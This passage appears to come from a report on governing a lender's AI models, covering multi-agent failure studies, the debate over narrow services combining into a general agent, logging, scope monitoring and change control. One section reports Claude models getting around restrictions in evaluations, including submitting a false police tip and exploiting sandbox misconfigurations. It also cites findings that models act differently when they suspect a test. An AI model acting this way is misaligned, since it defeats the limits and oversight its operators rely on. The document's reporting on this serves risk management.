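Banks have published little about failures between models, so the best experimental evidence comes from systems of several AI agents. In these studies, an agent is usually a general language model that has a role, such as planner or checker, and exchanges messages with other agents. The results therefore show what happens when developers divide work between models, as they would under the narrow plan, but not whether narrow models cooperate better or worse than general ones.

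*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,642 records of agents at work in seven popular frameworks. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. The paper identified 14 kinds of failure and sorted them into three groups.

| Group | Share of failures | What it might look like at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| System design | About 44% | Nobody specified whether the complaints summariser should include the amount in dispute |
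| Misalignment between agents | About 32% | The summariser leaves out a fact that the letter-drafting model needs |
| Checking the result | About 24% | Nobody compares the finished letter with the decision |

The agents ran on models from around the time of GPT-4o, so current systems probably fail less often. The share of failures from each cause is more useful than the failure rates, because it shows that many failures come from decisions developers make before any model runs, and a better model wouldn't necessarily correct a badly specified task.

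The studies have conflicting results on whether dividing the work helps. *Silo-Bench* (2026) compared groups of agents, each holding part of the information, with a single agent that had all of it. Even groups of two had success rates 15% to 49% lower than the single agent's. If the single agent solved 80% of tasks, a group of two would solve between 41% and 68%. On the harder tasks, groups of 50 had success rates at least 80% lower than the single agent's.

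Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, found larger differences in both directions. They tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and arrangements of agents, giving each the same computing budget. Groups of agents did up to 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. Every type of group did worse than a single agent on planning tasks in which each step constrains the next, by up to 70%. Adding agents also tended to lower performance when a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time.

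By the researchers' measure, agents working independently amplified errors 17.2 times, while groups with a central coordinator that checked their work amplified them 4.4 times. These figures describe errors in the record of each run, not rates of wrong answers. They support putting checks between the lender's models, but they don't measure how many wrong decisions those checks would prevent. The formula Kim, Gu and colleagues fitted to their results explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, so the lender would have to test its own chain of models.

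More recent work suggests that correcting errors matters more than avoiding them. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,211 debates in which agents answered a question incorrectly after more than one round with 500 successful debates. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of each group. Agents failed to recover from an error in 94% of the failed debates and 37% of the successful ones. An incorrect framing of the question persisted in 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones.

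Of the successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one error, so a validator who failed every chain with an intermediate error would reject many that work. Giving the agents access to relevant documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions, while increasing the number of agents from three to seven made no significant difference. This suggests that a second model is a more useful check if it can read the original complaint as well as the summary.

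These agents debated the same question, whereas the lender's models each do a different job in a fixed order. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a closer case, in which agents worked in sequence to produce a forecast. The later agents gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. The default formula could make the same mistake if it received a valuation with no indication of how uncertain it was.

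### Whether narrow models can add up to a general one

If a lender connects its narrow models freely enough, together they might do jobs that none can do alone. Testing each model's scope would then no longer show what the combined system can do. This possibility is central to a long-running debate about advanced AI.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that highly capable AI need not be a single agent with its own goals. Developers could instead build many services, each doing a limited task with limited resources. Together, the services would be as general as any single system because one of them would develop new services. Drexler thought this would be safer because people could test the services separately, reuse those that worked, and have independent systems check one another.

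Drexler saw no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and warned that connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He thought preventing this would be easier than controlling a single system that can modify itself, but called for more research on the conditions that cause it.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, responded in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, and weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified system. Many tasks, such as writing an essay about a complex idea, don't divide neatly into parts. Someone would also have to combine the services for each new task. An AI overseer that did this would need a broad understanding of the world, so it might be the kind of general agent the design was supposed to avoid. Ngo expected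 pressure for efficiency to remove people from the process and merge the services over time.

Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, also doubted that separate services would stay competitive. In his summary of *Reframing Superintelligence*, he pointed out that in fields such as computer vision, systems trained to do a whole task had overtaken those that people assembled from parts. In the comments, Wei Dai observed that a planning service with a limited task, such as producing a plan to cure cancer, could still produce a plan that would harm people. Shah replied that the danger would then lie in the plan, where he thought people could find it more easily, though he couldn't fully explain why.

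A lender can now easily build the overseer by licensing a general language model and letting it call the other 12 models. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a group could produce a financial report. One agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses trends, and a coordinator assigns the work and writes the summary. None of them could produce the report alone. The five Google DeepMind researchers argue that general intelligence might first appear in a large network of this type, perhaps without anyone recognising it immediately. They suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone.

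That scenario concerns much larger networks than a lender's, but validators can apply the same test on a small scale. The lender's 12 models can't take on new jobs together without a coordinator, because software connects them in eight fixed ways. If the lender added a coordinator, an employee could ask it for a list of customers who might borrow more, and it could use the models to value their homes, estimate their risk, set prices and draft offers. Nobody approved the models for marketing, but each would be doing something close to its normal job.

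Testing every combination is impractical. A coordinator that can call 12 models can choose from 2^12 − 12 − 1 = 4,083 groups of two or more, even before counting the different orders in which it could call them. The lender can instead restrict the coordinator to approved sequences and have other software block the rest. If the lender needs the coordinator to choose freely, validators should treat the whole system as a general model. The lender would then face the risks of a general model while still having to maintain 12 narrow ones.

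### How much logs can show

Separate models have an advantage over a single model because people can record what passes between them. In Shah's account of Drexler's proposal, services communicate through clearly defined channels, so people can follow the system as a whole even if they can't see how each service works. They can also look at a service's inputs to judge what information it could be using. If the lender stores every property value and default estimate, a validator can trace a wrong refusal back to the first wrong number. A general model that reads the whole application and writes the letter in one step leaves no such record, and its internal calculations are much harder to interpret.

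Logs are useful only if someone has time to read them and can recognise a fault, as Knight's 97 unread emails show. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finished without any error signal. When several language models judged the causes of failures, they could disagree about the details even when given the same information. A log would show that a property value was ten times too high, but not that a summary had left out half of a complaint. A log of messages between models also would not show effects that pass through customers or training data.

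Tomašev and colleagues point out that it can also be hard to establish who is accountable when many agents contribute to a result. If a refusal letter gives the wrong reason, the owners of the valuation model, the default formula and the letter-drafting model may each blame another step. A log helps to settle the dispute only if the lender has already decided who is responsible for the whole chain.

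The lender can get most of the benefits of logging with a general model by giving it one step at a time. It could ask for a property value, store the answer, and then ask for a default estimate in a separate request. The advantage therefore comes from dividing the work, though the planning results suggest that some tasks suffer when developers divide them. But with narrow models the lender has to divide the work, because the valuation model can't write a letter. With a general model, someone who wants faster answers can combine four steps by rewriting the instructions, and the lender would then have no record of the intermediate answers.

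## Keeping a model within its scope after deployment

Once validators have approved a model and people depend on it, someone usually starts using it for another purpose. The lender has to notice when this happens, decide whether the new use is acceptable, and be able to stop it.

### Four ways that scope widens

Users can give a model new tasks. The complaints team might find that its summariser writes well and start asking it to draft replies to customers, which is one of the summariser's prohibited uses.

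Managers can use a model's output for a decision it wasn't validated for. Suppose the fraud classifier still raises 400 correct alerts and 1,990 false ones a year. The false alerts do little harm while investigators check each one. Then the head of credit cards gets access to the scores and refuses a card to anyone who has triggered an alert. About 83% of those applicants are genuine, and nobody checks the alerts before refusing them. The classifier is as accurate as it was at validation, but the lender now relies on it for a decision that needs far greater accuracy.

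Developers can widen a model's scope after deployment by adding tools or data. They might let a model that summarises complaints read a customer's account history, and a few months later let it close complaints. After that, a bad summary could lead the model to close a complaint that nobody has read.

A model's scope can also widen without anyone deciding to widen it, because the people it serves change. Suppose the default formula predicts that 3% of 10,000 new borrowers will default. That rate is right for salaried borrowers, but the rate for self-employed borrowers is 6%. If 5% of the borrowers are self-employed, the lender should expect 315 defaults, close enough to the forecast of 300 that the difference could be chance. If an advertising campaign raises the self-employed share to 25%, the lender should expect 375 defaults, well outside the normal range. The extra defaults would appear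 only after a year, but the lender could detect the change in applicants within a month.

| How scope widens | What changes | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Users bring new tasks | The requests | Request logs |
| Managers reuse the output | The decision that follows | Records of who reads the output |
| Developers add tools or data | The surrounding software, and sometimes the model | Permissions and change records |
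| The population changes | The people behind the inputs | Monthly statistics on the inputs |

New tasks, reused outputs and a different population do not change the model, so a validator who reran the original tests would get the same results. Adding a tool often does not change the model either, but a test of the finished system can detect the addition. Adding an input to the default formula is easier to notice because developers have to refit the formula, which creates a new version.

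### Who noticed, and how late

Some AI software flags brain scans for early reading if they may show a blocked large artery, a common cause of stroke. In April 2022, the FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, a letter to health care providers, warned that some providers might not know the software was meant only to prioritize scans. The software can't rule out a blockage, and some products don't examine every artery in the brain. A doctor who treated an unflagged scan as clear could miss a stroke.

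The agency based the warning on information from real-world use, and gave no count of misuses or injuries. The warning came about four years after February 2018, when the FDA permitted marketing of Contact, a stroke-triage product from Viz.AI. Even then, the agency could only remind doctors, because clinicians may still use medical products outside the authorised purpose, according to BioWorld's *FDA advises on intended use of software*. The lender has more power over its own staff than the FDA has over doctors.

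Sellers can also widen a product's scope. AuntMinnie's *FDA hits RadLogics with warning letter* describes a company whose marketing, in the FDA's view, amounted to a major change in the intended use of its chest-scan software. The evidence included a November 2017 YouTube video. The chief executive replied that the company's website had shown cleared and uncleared products together. Medtech Insight's *AI-Based Screening Tool For Musculoskeletal Issues Gets US FDA Warning Letter* reports a similar case, in which Exer Labs' website offered a motion-analysis app to "screen and treat" Parkinson's disease and other conditions beyond its clearance. Staff may learn what a product can do from its advertising, so the lender should compare vendors' claims with its own list of approved uses.

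People can reuse a model's output for a decision outside its original scope, as a Wisconsin criminal court did. Corrections officials used COMPAS, a tool that scores a person's risk of reoffending, to help decide on treatment, supervision and parole. In 2013 a judge referred to Eric Loomis's score when sentencing him to prison. Loomis appealed, and in 2016, about three years after the sentence, the state's Supreme Court acknowledged that COMPAS was not designed for sentencing. It still let judges consider the scores, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required a warning that nobody had completed a study of the tool's accuracy on Wisconsin's population.

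People noticed much sooner when a customer-service chatbot went outside its scope. In January 2024 a customer of the delivery company DPD, unable to get help with a missing parcel, persuaded its chatbot to swear and to write a poem criticising the company, then posted the exchange online. DPD blamed a system update made the day before and switched off the AI part of the service.

These delays can't be taken as typical, because cases that nobody notices never get reported. But the difference between a day and several years makes sense, because a chatbot that swears at customers looks broken, whereas a risk score looks the same whichever decision it informs. None of the organisations using these tools discovered the problem by testing the tool again.

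### From guidance to a procedure

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other two agencies warn that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty and risk. When a bank extends a model to a new use, they say it is sound practice to consider further analysis of that use and its limits, and to review whether existing controls are still adequate. They also say monitoring checks whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or markets change, which covers a shift in population.

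A bank can follow this advice only if it knows that someone has extended a model's use. It therefore needs a written list of the model's uses and the events that trigger a review, as well as an owner who can suspend the model. The record for the fraud classifier might look like this.

| Part of the procedure | Entry for the fraud classifier |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | Choosing loan applications for investigators to check before the lender pays out |
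| Prohibited uses | Refusing anyone without an investigation; scoring existing customers |
| Triggers for review | A new team or program asks for the scores; monthly false alerts leave their normal range; a new customer group exceeds 10% of applications; developers add an input or a tool |
| Who can suspend use | Head of fraud; head of model validation |
| What happens during a suspension | Investigators check every application above $20,000 by hand |

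No list of prohibited uses can be complete, so the lender should require approval for any use it hasn't already permitted. It also makes sense to give two people the power to suspend the classifier, because the head of fraud knows the work best but has a reason to keep it running.

The power to suspend a model is of little use if nobody knows how to do it. Morrison Foerster notes that, under the OCC's framework for examiners, a bank may test how it would suspend one of its more consequential systems and recover. The lender could switch off the classifier for an afternoon each year and see whether the manual checks work.

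A review of a new use can be short. When the head of credit cards asks for the fraud scores, the validator already knows the classifier's error rates and needs to work out how they would affect the new decision. If card applicants resemble loan applicants, refusing everyone with an alert would turn away 1,990 genuine applicants to stop 400 frauds. That calculation takes minutes and would probably be enough to reject the request.

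If reviews are slow, staff have a reason to avoid them. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept that a bank may have an urgent business need to use a model before validation is complete, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. The lender could offer similar terms for a new use, such as a 30-day trial on 200 card applications in which an investigator still checks every alert.

### Instructions and permissions

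Written rules are enough to keep a formula within its scope, because only people can break them. With a general model, both the users and the model have to follow the rules, and a capable model may get around a restriction that a weaker one would have followed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by the company's Claude models, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around limits on data and on the models' own tools.

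Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that most of the cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic said the effects were minimal and that it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. The cases came from evaluations and internal use, so they don't show how often a lender's model would do the same.

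Discovery was slow in at least one case. On 18 July a Claude model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website. The police learned of it 81 days later, when Anthropic told them, and then found it marked as spam in the website's records. The model had a loose assignment, which was to make up example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. A narrower assignment might have prevented the problem, but a similar delay would be just as worrying at a lender.

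Suppose the lender tells a general model to summarise a complaint using only the complaint file. If the file is locked, a persistent model might look for the same facts in the customer's account notes. The lender could tell it not to, but removing its access to the notes would be safer.

Anthropic chose the same kind of limit. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company cut off live web access for internal evaluations. Such limits also block useful actions along with harmful ones. The lender's summariser would no longer find a relevant fact in the account notes, even when staff wanted it to.

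People can also set permissions wrongly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search of recent evaluation records for cases where a model had escaped its sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from other systems. The company found no escapes in evaluations that used its sandbox tools. It did find configuration mistakes that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. Anthropic has added a classifier that checks for attempts to escape or aggressively probe the environment. When it detects one, it stops the action from running, ends the task and alerts a person.

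One general model with 12 uses needs a separate set of permissions for each use. Suppose each use needs access to three data sources or actions that no other use needs. If the lender runs all 12 through one account, each use has 36 permissions, including 33 it doesn't need. The lender can avoid this by creating an account for each use. Excess permissions matter less for the seven numerical models in the narrow plan, because a formula that returns a probability can't open another file.

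Testing a model before approval can't settle how it will respond to restrictions in use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. The tests covered long tasks in which an agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the evaluations than in real use, though one might fear the reverse.

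A possible explanation is that models guess what a test is for and sometimes guess wrong. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test shifted its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. The lender shouldn't assume that its own tests will err in the same direction, so it has to measure what happens in use.

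### A monthly sample of 400 requests

The lender can estimate how often people use a model outside its scope by reading a random sample of requests. Suppose the summariser receives 20,000 requests a month and a reviewer reads 400 of them. If out-of-scope requests rise from 1% to 6% of the total, or from 200 to 1,200 a month, the number in the sample should rise from about four to about 24.

The number will vary by chance, so the lender needs a threshold. The table shows what happens if ten or more cases trigger a review.

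| True share out of scope | Expected cases in the sample | Chance of triggering a review that month |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 0.8% |
| 2% | 8 | 28% |
| 3% | 12 | 76% |
| 6% | 24 | More than 99.9% |

At the normal rate of 1%, the lender would have a false alarm about once in ten years. It would almost certainly notice a rise to 6% within the first month. A rise to 2% could take longer, though the chance of noticing it within six months is about 86%.

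The count alone would miss a small but serious problem. Suppose one team starts sending the summariser 100 requests a month about how much compensation to pay. That adds only two cases to the sample, which would usually leave the total below ten. The reviewer should therefore record what each out-of-scope request was for and who sent it. Two requests about compensation from the same team would justify a phone call, whatever the total. Under the OCC's framework, as Morrison Foerster describes it, monitoring may similarly cover rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance.

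If a lender has one general model, each use that accepts free text needs its own sample. A single sample of 400 from all 12 uses would include about 33 requests from each if they were equally busy. A rise from 1% to 6% in one use would then increase the expected total in the sample from 4 to fewer than 6, and the lender would probably miss it.

### Missing logs and unchecked reviewers

A reviewer can sample only what the lender has recorded. Suppose half of the 20,000 requests come through the complaints software, which logs them, and the other half come through a chat window that doesn't. If 1% of the logged requests and 11% of the unlogged ones are out of scope, the overall share is 6%, but the monthly sample would still contain only about four out-of-scope requests. This pattern is plausible because people are more likely to experiment in a chat window than in software built for one job.

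Request logs also don't record how an answer is used afterwards. If a manager reuses fraud scores for credit cards, the requests for those scores look the same as before. The lender would have to check who has read the database where it stores the scores, and even that would miss someone who copied them into a spreadsheet.

Many banks lack the basic records. WatersTechnology's *A third of banks do not maintain logs for GenAI models* reports results from the 2026 model risk study by Risk.net's benchmarking service. Roughly half of the banks keep logs of their generative models but use them mainly for audits or to investigate after something has gone wrong. Only one firm, a specialist European lender, registers and reviews a complete record of prompts and outputs. Logs kept for investigations let a bank find out how long a problem has lasted, but they won't alert anyone to it.

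Reading every request may be unnecessary. For the lender's summariser, a sample of 400 out of 20,000 is enough to detect a large change, so banks that already keep logs could start sampling at modest cost. Other banks would need to collect logs first.

The lender also has to know whether its reviewers recognise out-of-scope requests. If reviewers miss half of these requests, a true share of 6% would produce 12 reported cases instead of 24. WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls* reports that only one in five banks in the same study use tools to measure whether human review of generative AI works. This group includes four of the six responding global systemically important banks, which are so large or connected that their failure could damage the world's financial system. Banks with these tools track, for example, how many errors reviewers detect and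 how often they refer a case to someone else, while other banks rely on judgement.

The lender could test its reviewers by adding 50 known out-of-scope requests to their work over several months. If they caught 40, it would estimate their detection rate at 80%, with a margin of about 11 points either way. It could then divide the number of real cases they report by 0.8 to better estimate the true number. If all the reviewers miss the same kind of request, the written scope may be unclear.

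### Approving some changes in advance

If every small change needed full validation, the lender's validators would have little time for anything else. The FDA's method for sorting changes to medical AI is the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and the FDA reviews both together. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what the plan should contain, and the FDA issued the current version in August 2025.

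A plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second is a protocol that sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change, including the results it must achieve. The third is an impact assessment, which covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will control those risks. Only changes that would otherwise need a new submission belong in the plan. The manufacturer can make smaller changes without a plan but has to document them.

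Before changing the device, the manufacturer checks whether it has followed the protocol and whether the plan includes the change. If so, it records the change and goes ahead. A significant change that isn't in the plan probably needs a new submission. A planned change usually needs one too if the device fails any of the agreed tests. The manufacturer can't decide afterwards that a slightly lower score is good enough, and the FDA can take legal action against a manufacturer that departs from its plan.

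A lender could use the same approach without the legal machinery.

| Change | What the lender does |
|---|---|
| Refit the default formula on newer loans, with the same 20 inputs | Goes ahead if it passes the agreed tests |
| Move the fraud threshold within an agreed range | Goes ahead and records the change |
| Retrain the summariser on new approved summaries | Goes ahead if it passes tests of both accuracy and scope |
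| Add a 21st input to the default formula | Reopens validation |
| Start lending to a new group of customers | Reopens validation for that group |
| Let the summariser close complaints | Reopens validation, including permissions |
| Adopt a new version of the general model | Reopens validation for all 12 uses |

The lender can define the first three changes before they happen. The next three alter the information a model uses, the people it serves or the actions that follow, so they change its scope. A new version of the general model may be intended for the same uses, but the lender can't describe in advance what the vendor will alter, so it can't approve the change in advance. It can still save time by agreeing on the tests beforehand.

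The FDA's rules also guard against gradual decline. A manufacturer that seeks clearance by comparing a new device with an older one that has a change control plan must use the version of the older device that existed before any changes under the plan. The lender could adopt a similar rule for retraining. If each new version of the summariser may be up to half a percentage point less accurate than the one before, it could be four points worse after eight retrainings without having failed a test. If the lender instead compared each version with the one its validators first approved, that decline would fail the test at the second retraining.

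Users need to know about changes too. The FDA recommends that a device's labelling state that the device has a plan and, where appropriate, describe the changes made and the device's current performance. When the lender retrains its summariser, the complaints team should get a short note on what changed. The people who read the summaries every day may notice a fault before the next monthly sample reveals it.

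### The work for 12 models and for one

Two of the four ways that scope widens depend little on which plan the lender chooses. A manager can reuse a fraud score from either kind of model, and a new group of customers will apply for loans whichever one the lender uses. Either way, the lender needs to record who reads each output and watch its customer statistics.

The plans differ in how much work it takes to detect new tasks, though by less than the number of models suggests. If a reviewer needs two minutes to decide whether a request is in scope, a sample of 400 takes about 13 hours. Under either plan, each of the five text uses needs one such sample a month, or about 67 hours in total, because even a fine-tuned summariser may respond to requests outside its scope. The seven numerical uses need no such review with narrow models, which accept only a fixed list of inputs.

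With a general model, the answer depends on whether staff can type their own requests. If software builds every request for a default estimate from the same template, other software can check that the template hasn't changed. If staff can type their own requests for all 12 uses, the reading rises to 160 hours a month, about one full-time job. The lender could avoid most of that increase by letting staff reach the numerical uses only through its own software.

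Change control favours narrow models more clearly. They require more paperwork at the start, because the lender would write 12 full plans for them, but only one shared plan and 12 short additions for the general model. However, the lender decides when to retrain a narrow model and can describe most changes beforehand. For the general model, the vendor controls the most important change, the release of a new version, and each new version requires the retesting that took 17 person-weeks in the staffing example.

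Instructions need change control as well, and a general model depends on them for every use. If staff edited each of its 12 sets of instructions once a month, they would make 144 edits a year. An edit that corrects the tone of a letter could go ahead once staff have rerun old cases. But adding the four words "and suggest suitable compensation" creates a new use, so someone other than the editor should read each change before it takes effect.
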